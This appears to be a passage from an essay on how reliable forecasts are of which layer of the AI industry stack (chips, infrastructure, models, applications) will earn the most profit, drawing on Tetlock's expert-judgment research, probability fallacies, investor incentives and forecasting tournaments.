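| Bornstein and colleagues, January 2023 | Infrastructure, models, applications |
| Huang (2026), in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* | Energy, chips, infrastructure, models, applications |
| Palihapitiya (2026), in *Deep Dive* | Infrastructure, chips, data, models, execution, applications |

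In the 2023 map, infrastructure includes both chips and cloud services. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, uses the word for a layer above chips that consists of data centres, including their land, cooling and networks. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya uses it for the bottom layer, which consists of power, cooling and critical minerals. A forecast that infrastructure will win therefore covers Nvidia's chips under the first definition but not under the other two.

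Huang's own map changes too. At Davos in January 2026, he grouped chips with "computing infrastructure" and listed cloud data centres separately (Quartz, 2026). In his March keynote, he listed infrastructure before chips, and the bottom layer was "land, power, and shell" (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). Other maps divide the upper layers differently. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Who Profits the Most From Generative AI?* separates general models from ones adapted to particular tasks, and the venture firm NFX counts three layers of models.

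Some of these changes reflect real events. Energy deserves its own layer if, as Huang writes, it now limits how much AI the industry can run. But the people drawing the maps also have interests. Huang says economic value is created in applications, and that every successful application increases demand for the layers below, including the chips Nvidia sells. Palihapitiya looks for "fulcrum assets", points that everything above them depends on, which are similar to Teece's scarce assets. He writes that the people who "got the stack right" have won every era of computing. That claim is hard to test, because someone drawing a map afterwards can define a layer around whichever company won.

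Splitting a layer can change the winner without changing anyone's profit. Suppose energy companies earn $10 billion of gross profit from AI, chip companies $28 billion, data centres $22 billion, model makers $25 billion and application companies $35 billion. Infrastructure wins with $60 billion if the first three count as one layer, but applications win with $35 billion if they count separately.

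### Which layer does ChatGPT belong to?

ChatGPT is a finished product that people use directly, and OpenAI also trains the models it runs on. Bornstein and colleagues listed ChatGPT among the models, although their definition of applications included user-facing products that run on a company's own model. Counting ChatGPT in either layer is reasonable, but the two choices give different scores. If a model maker earns $20 billion from finished products, moving that revenue from the model layer to the application layer changes the gap between the two layers by $40 billion.

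Splitting the revenue between the model and application layers requires an invented price for the model, though it seems fairer. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and the same use would cost $12 at the price OpenAI charges outside developers. The model layer could get $12 and the application layer $8. For a heavy user with $50 of use at that price, the application layer would show a $30 loss. OpenAI might still make money on that subscriber, because its own computing cost could be well below $20. The application layer's profit would depend mostly on what OpenAI charges outside developers, and a cut in that price would make ChatGPT look more profitable as an application even if ChatGPT hadn't changed.

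## How long arguments and incentives produce overconfidence

Even if everyone agreed on where each layer of the stack begins and ends, a forecast that one of them will win would still depend on several smaller forecasts. Take the thesis that application companies will earn more gross profit than model makers in 2030. A typical argument for it relies on five conditions:

1. Several companies' models become about equally good.
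2. Competition pushes the price of models close to the cost of running them.
3. Customers can switch models cheaply.
4. Model makers don't take over the finished products.
5. Governments let application companies buy from whichever model maker they like.

Suppose an investor's forecast depends on five conditions. The investor gives the first an 80% chance, and each later one an 80% chance if all the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, but someone who found every step convincing may feel about 80% sure of the conclusion. To be 80% sure of all five, they would have to be about 96% sure of each one, given the earlier ones.

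IDC's Itanium forecast, which missed by 95%, had the same structure, since it needed several separate things to go right.

### When multiplying misleads

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, thinks this kind of multiplication often gives answers that are far too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

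*Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post that reproduces the argument, attributes the error to people changing their view of Trump much less when they imagine him winning the first four stages than they would if they saw it happen. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry, calculates that this implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Both numbers would have sounded overconfident a few months earlier.

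Investors can easily make the same mistake with the AI thesis. Suppose all five conditions depend on whether rivals can easily copy the leading models, and there is an even chance that they can. Each condition has a 95% chance of holding if copying is easy and a 45% chance if it's hard, so each has a 70% chance overall.

| Condition | Chance on its own | Chance if all the earlier ones hold |
|---|---|---|
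| First | 70% | 70% |
| Second | 70% | 79% |
| Third | 70% | 86% |
| Fourth | 70% | 90% |
| Fifth | 70% | 93% |
| All five (product) | 17% | 40% |

The right-hand column gives the correct answer, because each condition that holds is evidence that copying is easy. An investor who multiplies the probabilities in the middle column gets less than half the true probability.

One condition can also make another less likely. If competition wipes out the profit from selling models, as the second condition requires, model makers have more reason to move into finished products, which makes the fourth less likely. Multiplying the two separate probabilities then overstates the chance that both conditions hold.

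Yudkowsky also objects that an outcome can often come about in several ways. Applications might win even if models stay expensive, perhaps because customers won't give up products that hold years of their records. They might also lose when all five conditions hold, if competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. If applications win 80% of the time when all five hold and 25% of the time otherwise, then with the original 33% chance of all five holding, their overall chance is 0.33 × 0.8 + 0.67 × 0.25, or about 43%.

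The 33% is only the chance that one argument works, and it is easy to manipulate. A sceptic can lower it to 11% by splitting the argument into ten conditions at 80% each. An enthusiast can do the reverse, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out, by listing many routes to the same result. Five independent routes at 15% each give a 56% chance that at least one works, but only 23% if the real chance of each is 5%. Estimates like 15% sound reasonable, so few readers will object to them.

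### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Most investors judge a forecast by how plausible its story sounds, rather than by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, so they tend to overestimate how likely it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed that people often think a detailed story is more probable than a less detailed version of it. This is impossible, because an extra detail can't make a story more probable. They called this error the conjunction fallacy.

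In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. The forecasters also gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and a 0.36% chance to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

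Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen, and that the first, higher probability raises their estimate of the second. An investor could easily make this mistake with AI. There may be an 80% chance that profit moves to applications if models become a commodity, but if models have only a 50% chance of becoming one, the chance of both is 40%.

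In one test, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to an unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. The apparent link between age and heart attacks evidently caused many of the errors.

The first group in the Istanbul study may not have thought of an invasion, since no forecaster saw both versions. In that case, the first group's number was too low, and the second group was right to give a higher one once they had the idea. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of the smaller oil effect, which is that a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices. But most students in the heart-attack test got it wrong even though they saw both statements side by side.

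According to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. An investor could ask in how many of 100 possible futures the leading models become equally good, and then in how many of those futures prices also fall. This wording makes it hard to give a second number larger than the first.

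Stories also make it easy to overlook the ways a plan can fail. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make a sequence of likely steps seem more probable than a failure that is equally probable but could happen in many unlikely ways. An AI application company might fail because Microsoft offers a similar feature for free, its supplier raises prices, or its customers build the software themselves. If a company could fail in eight independent ways, each with an 8% chance, it has about a 50% chance of failing.

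### The case at hand and similar cases

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. The paper calls forecasting from the details of one case the inside view, and starting from the results of similar cases the outside view.

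Kahneman had made this mistake himself. He was on a team that expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member, Seymour, knew that similar teams had taken seven to ten years or given up, and thought this team was slightly worse than average. The work took eight years. Kahneman writes in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the outside view in this case "was surely a fluke". He claims only that the results of well-chosen similar cases give a rough idea of what to expect, and may show that the inside view isn't even close.

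Details of the case still matter. Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height. The starting point is the average for women in her city, but someone who learns that her son plays centre for his school basketball team should guess higher. An investor in legal software can start from how often venture-backed software companies succeed, then adjust for this company's product and customers. The adjustment should be large only if similar details have distinguished successful companies from failed ones in the past.

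Kahneman and Lovallo also thought that treating each choice as unique makes people too cautious, because they don't notice how risks average out over many choices. A venture investor might therefore reject a company with a 5% chance of returning 60 times their money, which would be a good investment as one of fifty, while being far too sure of the thesis behind the companies they do buy.

### Twenty years of expert forecasts

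The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003, he had collected 82,361 forecasts, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives the total as about 28,000. The counts probably differ because a typical question had three possible outcomes and the experts gave a probability for each.

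A typical question asked whether a government would lose, keep or gain strength at the next election. Another, described by Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, asked whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Tetlock compared the experts with statistical rules and with random guessing, which he pictured as a chimp throwing darts. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the scores on his main measure, where higher is better.

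| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models using recent data (autoregressive distributed lag) | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each country's trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each country's trend | 0.025 |
| Experts who drew on many ideas ("foxes") | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Experts who relied on one big idea ("hedgehogs") | −0.025 |
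| Recent base rates, narrow and broad versions | −0.025 and −0.045 |

The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and less accurate than simple extrapolation. The best human forecasters explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models explained 47% on average. But simple rules that set each outcome's probability to its recent frequency did worse than guessing, so a base rate from the wrong period can be worse than no information.

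The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that events they called 90% likely happened only about 70% of the time. By Brier score, those forecasts are no better than saying 50% every time.

The experts' style of thinking made a significant difference to their accuracy, but their education, experience and access to classified information did not. Tetlock described two styles, using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms "fox" and "hedgehog". Foxes used many sources, qualified their claims and tolerated contradictions. Hedgehogs applied one theory to everything and were more likely to call events certain or impossible.

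Hedgehogs forecast worse in their own field than outside it, while foxes forecast better. Hedgehogs' long-term forecasts in their own field were especially weak, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock explains that hedgehogs use what they know selectively "to justify increasingly extreme predictions".

Hedgehogs also learned less from being wrong. Tetlock compared how much experts changed their views with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. After a wrong forecast, hedgehogs made 19% of the required change and foxes made 59%. So if a failed forecast should have cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 40%, a typical hedgehog would still have been 72% confident, and a typical fox 56%. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs made 80% of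 the required change and foxes made 60%. A hedgehog whose forecasts did no better than chance could therefore grow more and more confident.

Many experts defended failed forecasts by saying they had been nearly right, or right but early. Investors can always say they were early if their AI forecast had no deadline.

An essay that explains the whole AI industry with one idea, such as the claim that models are a commodity, looks like hedgehog reasoning. But not all investors reason this way. Bornstein and colleagues considered several outcomes and named no winner, and Sequoia publicly gave up most of its data flywheel theory after a year.

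### Objections to Tetlock's study

The economist Bryan Caplan admires the book but thinks Tetlock made the experts look worse than they are. In *Tackling Tetlock*, Caplan points out that the study deliberately left out questions the experts would consider dumb, the ones they mostly agree on and get right. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he adds that the multiple-choice format helped random guessing. Someone guessing economic growth at random might say 40%, but Tetlock offered three sensible ranges, so a random guess was right a third of the time. In the one comparison with ordinary people, Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than both the experts and random guessing.

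Caplan's criticism is a good reason not to ignore experts in general. It matters less for forecasts of the winning AI layer, because that question is about as controversial as any Tetlock asked, and someone guessing at random would be choosing from about three options.

Another economist, John Cochrane, argued in reply to Gardner and Tetlock that experts are better at conditional forecasts, such as what a tax rise would do, and that concentrating on one good theory helps them make these. If so, investors may be good at saying what would follow if models became interchangeable, but they would still have to forecast whether that will happen. Gardner and Tetlock answered in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that conditional forecasts are very hard to check, because the forecaster can always say that the condition wasn't quite met. They also found almost no evidence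 that experts predict the conditions any better than the results.

Hedgehogs make more than their share of spectacular correct predictions. Winston Churchill recognized the danger of Nazi Germany in 1933, but he was just as certain about self-government for India, and badly wrong. Tetlock tried giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but no reasonable amount made up for the hedgehogs' misses. Venture capital may be an exception, since one success can pay for dozens of failures. Even there, a bold thesis is worth having only if the gains from the extra winners it finds exceed the extra price investors pay because the thesis is popular.

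Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest that hedgehogs can be useful even when they are wrong. Tschoegl forecast the Japanese economy for a bank's clients, and the fund managers among them wanted a range of opinions as well as an average. He describes their habits with a rule of thumb, which is to consult four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one, then average the six forecasts and measure how widely they vary. An investor could read AI essays the same way, using the most extreme ones to judge how extreme the outcome might be.

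The study's biggest limitation here is that it didn't test investors predicting winning technologies. Investors lose money when they are wrong, which should make them more careful. But they may wait ten years to find out whether they were wrong, and by then it can be hard to tell whether a loss came from a bad thesis or bad luck.

### What investors gain by publishing

Tetlock's experts were overconfident even though they were anonymous and had no audience to impress. Investors who publish their forecasts have the added incentive of selling something to their readers. Confluence VC (2026), a newsletter for venture investors, collected predictions for the year and warned that the people making them have an incentive to "talk their book", or promote what they already own.

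Attention can also help an investor raise money. Clay Norris, who runs the venture firm Outlaw, writes in the newsletter that institutions increasingly consider who reads and trusts a new fund manager. He doubts that anyone without family money can raise a new fund today unless they write constantly and are "very opinionated". A reputation for strong views may also help an investor attract founders, and the views don't need to be accurate for either purpose.

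Some investors disclose their financial interest when they make a forecast. Nick Moran of New Stack predicted that a small number of AI companies would prove their worth in 2026, and gave two examples, both of which he labelled as his firm's portfolio companies. He also endorsed what he called the consensus view, that application companies would give better venture returns than model makers that year. That view looks doubtful now that Anthropic has listed at well over $1 trillion, though the returns on private application companies aren't public.

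Readers can spot other interests only if they know where the forecaster works. Andrew Ferguson of Databricks Ventures predicted that companies would cut overlapping AI tools and spend the savings on proven products, which would suit Databricks, a large seller of data software. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) publishes its partners' commentary on the same website where it announces its investments.

Investors whose forecasts match their holdings may still be sincere. Someone who believes the application layer will win would buy application companies and write essays in favour of them even without intending to promote anything. Readers can't tell from a published essay whether the investor wrote it out of belief or to promote a holding. They could learn more by comparing the dates of the essay and the purchase, since an investor who publishes before buying has less to promote.

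Even honest investors can produce a biased set of published forecasts, because the most enthusiastic are the most likely to write. Suppose applications have a 33% chance of winning, and ten investors make independent estimates that are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten will be about 48% on average. If only that investor publishes, readers see an estimate that is about 15 points too high.

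Investors also lose little by being wrong in public. Moran notes that venture capitalists were predicting, for the third year in a row, that companies would finally see real returns from AI in the coming year. Consider a hypothetical firm that would attract 20 extra pitches from founders with a bold thesis and 5 with a cautious one. The bold thesis has a 70% chance of being wrong, and a public failure would lose the firm 40 pitches. If the chance that anyone checks is 10%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 × 40, or about 3 pitches, so the firm still gets more pitches by being bold. If someone always checked, the expected loss would be 28, and the firm would do better to be cautious.

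Well-known forecasters have little reason to agree to such checks. Gardner and Tetlock argue that a famous pundit who enters a forecasting contest will probably do no better than their own readers, and so will lose status even with a respectable score. Customers often don't ask for checks either. The economist Robin Hanson tried to sell companies internal betting markets for forecasting sales and project deadlines. Most accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate, but they weren't interested. During the Second World War, the statistician Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general knew this but "needs them for planning purposes".

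Vague wording also protects forecasters from being proved wrong. *Open Models and Maturation* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and Harris, May 2024) called AI a "very fluid space", which was true but could hardly have turned out false. By contrast, Rex Woodbury of the venture firm Daybreak predicted in Confluence VC's collection that per-user pricing would fall below about 30% of new software revenue in 2026, which anyone with the right sales data could check.

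It's unclear how much of the overconfidence comes from incentives. Tetlock found that experts who cared more about influencing people than about accuracy were no less accurate and no more likely to be hedgehogs. Incentives may have more effect on whose forecasts people hear. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* reports Tetlock's finding that the experts most in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

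### Can a thesis make itself come true?

A forecast about an industry can affect the outcome by changing what people in the industry do. If a respected firm predicts that applications will win, founders may start application companies, engineers may join them and other investors may fund them. With more money, those companies can build better products and charge less while they look for customers.

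This could matter most in markets with increasing returns, where a small early lead can decide the result. In a two-technology example of Arthur's model, an investor who pays for two extra adopters at the start raises one technology's chance of winning from 50% to 67%. Publicity might have a similar effect without payment, as when false download counts turned unpopular songs into real hits.

Investors have a harder time making a thesis about a whole layer come true this way, because their money also creates competitors. If they fund ten legal software companies instead of two, lawyers may get better products at lower prices while the companies earn less. Some of the money also leaves the layer. At the rates in the earlier $100 example, when application companies spend a $1 billion investment, they add $300 million to the model makers' revenue and $150 million to the cloud providers'.

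Investors may also earn nothing extra from a correct forecast about companies if share prices already reflect it. Cochrane points out that if people knew the stock market would rise tomorrow, they would buy today, and the price would rise at once.

A thesis probably has its strongest effect on individual companies. A well-known investor's support can help a start-up hire people and reassure customers that it will survive. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare companies that investors promoted with similar ones they didn't, which is difficult because investors choose the companies they think are best. But business-to-business exchanges had plenty of publicity and money in 2000, and most still failed because buyers and suppliers didn't want what they offered.

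## How accuracy changes with the time horizon and the breadth of the question

People who distrust broad forecasts often recommend narrow questions about the near future. A question about Nvidia's gross margin next quarter, for example, is both narrower and shorter-term than one about the winning layer. But narrowness alone doesn't make a forecast accurate. IDC's forecast of $28 billion in Itanium sales and Gartner's forecast for Windows Phone each gave a number and a year, and both were badly wrong four years later.

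Forecasts seem to be more accurate over shorter horizons. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts for the next ten years passed their test much more often than longer-range ones. But short-range questions may be easier, in which case a good score on them is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

Suppose a near-term question asks about an event that happens 80% of the time, such as whether a growing software company will report higher revenue next year. A forecaster who always says 80% gets an average Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. On a hypothetical long-term question with a base rate of one in three, a forecaster who always says one in three gets 0.222.

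| Question | Base rate | Benchmark's Brier score | Forecaster's Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Long-term | 33% | 0.222 | 0.18 | 19% |

The forecaster has a better raw score on the near-term question but does no better than the base rate. On the long-term question, the forecaster beats the base rate despite a worse raw score. A study that reports only raw scores can therefore make short-range forecasters look skilled when their questions were just easier.

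Skill scores need a sensible base rate, though, which forecasts of the winning AI layer lack.

### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

The best evidence on long horizons comes from a side project of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, in which 13 people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 people made them in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

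The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. They wanted questions on which 5–25% of cases would change over 25 years, so that the forecasts would be neither nearly impossible nor obvious. Naming the American president 25 years in advance would be too hard for any forecaster, and judging whether Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build a bomb would be too easy.

They compared the forecasters with a benchmark that always predicted the actual frequency of change for each period. This benchmark is demanding because nobody knew those frequencies in advance. The skill scores below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded Brier scores.

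| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | Benchmark's Brier score | Specialists | Other forecasters | Specialists' skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Unclear |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
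| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Only one of the 42 five-year nuclear questions ended in a change (Pakistan, asked about in 1997), and rounding alone means the specialists' skill score could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.35. Their raw score was best at five years, but their skill is also hardest to establish at that horizon. At 25 years their raw score was more than twice as bad, yet they clearly beat the benchmark. On border questions, the specialists did no better than the other forecasters, and most of the skill had gone by 25 years.

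*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, uses another measure: the chance that a case that changed had received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. On nuclear weapons, the specialists scored 98% for 5-year forecasts and 97% for 25-year forecasts, while the others fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, both groups fell from 86% to 75%.

One of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, suggested that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that outsiders don't notice. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them, but borders change for many reasons. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, adds that nuclear programmes are so technical that even a well-informed newspaper reader can misjudge them, whereas border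 disputes are easier for outsiders to follow.

The individual forecasts fit these explanations. Specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71–75% chance of declaring themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, while non-specialists gave them 51–54%. Specialists also gave lower chances to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which stayed non-nuclear. Specialists did slightly worse on Iran, giving it a 52% chance when non-specialists gave it 46%.

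Forecasting where profit will go in the AI stack seems more like forecasting border changes than the spread of nuclear weapons, because profit can shift for many reasons, including a chip shortage, a price war or a new kind of product. It also shifts faster than either of those changes. If the comparison is right, expertise in AI would add little to a five-year forecast of the winning layer, but nobody has tested this.

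The study also found that most forecasters who gave at least a 10% chance of change in the first five years raised it too little for longer periods. A 10% chance in each five-year period compounds to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. An investor could make the same mistake about a leading model maker. If it has a 20% chance of losing its lead each year, the chance that it keeps the lead for five years is only 33%.

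Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study had few forecasters, who spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. They also describe the questions as easy and the historical period as placid. The results are good evidence that some 25-year forecasts can show skill, but they don't show how many can.

### What happens as the closing date nears

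The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, ran a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics for American intelligence agencies. Most questions closed within about a year. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the results by horizon. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants were roughly as good as chance at predicting which events would happen. Superforecasters, the top 2% of participants, were much better than chance at that point, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right.

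The superforecasters' results suggest that good forecasters are only slightly less accurate a year ahead than four months ahead. Their accuracy improved as the questions neared their closing dates, partly because many questions were about whether something would happen by a certain date. Such questions get easier as time runs out, even for someone who learns nothing about the future.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within a year and is equally likely to strike on any day that it hasn't happened yet. A forecaster who knows only this should lower the estimate as the days pass:

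| Time left, if the event hasn't happened | Correct probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% | 0.25 |
| 6 months | 29% | 0.21 |
| 1 month | 6% | 0.05 |

The expected score improves fivefold, but the skill score stays at zero against a benchmark that makes the same adjustment.

This makes it easy to get a good score by waiting. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, analysed data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from the project. They point out that the usual tournament score averages a person's errors only from the day of their first forecast, so someone who joins in the last week is scored only on the easiest part of the question. Filling in the group's average for the missing days still rewards latecomers, because that average improves too.

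One proposed score also counts the days before a forecaster joins and gives more weight to errors near the closing date, when forecasters have less excuse for them. Under this score, the training and teamwork that earlier research credited with improving forecasts may not help. So some of the best-known results on how to forecast well depend on how researchers treat timing.

### A tournament on an industry in upheaval

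In the closest study of industry foresight, researchers at the Wharton School ran public forecasting tournaments on electric and self-driving vehicles from 2016 to 2019, while carmakers, technology companies and regulators were changing their plans.

*Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018) describes a forecasting tournament that ran from July 2017 to August 2018. Nearly 1,600 people made about 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, such as how many Model 3 cars Tesla would deliver and whether General Motors would test a self-driving car in New York. Every question had a closing date and a public source for the answer.

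The crowd's consensus was right from the beginning on five of the 17 questions. On five others, it changed sharply to the right answer between seven months and a few weeks before the question closed. It moved to the right answer gradually on another five, and was still wrong at the end on two. An investor who had to act on the first day would have had a much less reliable forecast than the final results suggest.

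Most early errors came from too much optimism about change. The crowd was initially optimistic on five of the nine questions about electric vehicles and grew more pessimistic on all five. Eight of the nine ended with "no" or the lowest range, so always choosing the least dramatic answer would have worked very well. Only the question about battery costs, which were still falling quickly, ended well for electric vehicles. This fits older technology forecasts, in which steady cost improvements were the easiest thing to predict.

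One of the two failures came from a sudden change. The crowd settled on a 15% chance that Waymo, Google's sister company, would open a driverless service to the public by July 2018. The question resolved as "yes" in March, which gave that forecast a Brier score of 0.72. The other came from careless reading. Most people expected Tesla to deliver 36,000 to 43,000 Model 3 cars in a year because they relied on a website that estimated production. The question was about deliveries, which totaled 28,394. Forecasters didn't correct their answers even after Tesla published its delivery figures.

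In *Peering into a crystal ball*, Kapoor and Wilde (2023) used the tournaments to study why some people forecast an industry better than others. When people who forecast well got new information, they changed their forecasts by roughly the amount Bayes' theorem requires. This held regardless of experience or expertise. People who never updated their forecasts were significantly less accurate, as were those who overreacted.

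For example, suppose a forecaster gives a driverless service a 30% chance of opening this year. The company then gets a permit, which is twice as likely if the service will open this year as if it won't. The correct new forecast is 46%, with an expected Brier score of 0.249. Staying at 30% raises the expected score to 0.275, and jumping to 80% raises it to 0.363.

The benefit of updating well shrank when uncertainty was high. Kapoor and Wilde describe this kind of updating as mentally demanding, and there may also be less to gain from it. If the permit were only 1.1 times as likely when the service was going to open as when it wasn't, the correct forecast would rise from 30% to 32%, which would improve the expected score by less than 0.001. News about the winning AI layer is often similarly weak evidence. A price cut by a model maker might mean that models are becoming a commodity, or that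 the company has found a cheaper way to run them.

Participants in such tournaments choose how often to update, so some of the advantage may come from diligence. Diligence wouldn't explain why people who updated too much did badly.

The tournaments also provide the most direct evidence on breadth. In the dissertation *Cognitive Microfoundations of Industry Foresight and Strategic Investments*, Wilde (2023) analyzed more than 21,000 forecasts by over 3,500 people and sorted the problems by how complex and how well-structured they were. Forecasts were most accurate on simple, well-structured problems and least accurate on complex, ill-structured ones, where poor updating was especially harmful. "Which layer will win?" is a very complex, ill-structured question, so this result supports asking narrower ones.

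The 2017–18 tournament didn't directly test investors' forecasts, because it had no question on whether carmakers, battery suppliers or software companies would end up with the industry's profit.

### Experts against simple rules

Experts can forecast poorly even when the question is narrow and they have plenty of data. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) gave teams of social scientists past figures for 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarization and support for the two main parties, and asked them to predict future values. In the first tournament, which began in May 2020, 86 teams forecast a year ahead. Six months later, 120 teams made forecasts using newer data.

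The researchers compared the teams of scientists with three simple rules. One used the historical average, another a random walk (the latest value plus typical random changes), and the third a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three rules on only one of the 12 measures. In the second, they beat all three on five, but their errors on polarization were about twice as large as those of the straight-line trend.

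The scientists weren't significantly more accurate overall than 802 members of the public either, although they did better on four measures. The more accurate teams tended to have published on the subject, combine several disciplines, use simpler models and base their forecasts on past data.

The scientists did better in the second tournament, which had a shorter horizon, but they also had six more months of data from the pandemic, so the researchers can't fully separate the two effects. The pandemic also made the first year unusually hard to predict, for the simple rules as well as for the scientists. The results are a good reason to ask anyone who forecasts next year's AI revenue whether they can do so more accurately than a straight-line extrapolation of past revenue.

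### Short-range forecasts about AI

AI forecasters have often expected too little change, the opposite of the car forecasters' mistake. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict global risks and the trends behind them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

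Four of these questions were about AI test results. The superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. All four questions were narrow, with clear rules and a horizon of about three years.

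The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So the forecasters had trouble telling which technologies would advance quickly, and weren't simply cautious about technology in general.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules across the 38 questions, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving trends, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

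One-year forecasts of AI test scores have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey taken at the end of 2024. It asked 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
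| Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

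On all five tests, the median forecast was much more accurate than assuming no change. The starting values for two tests soon became outdated, though, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the software score to about 72% and the mathematics score to 24%.

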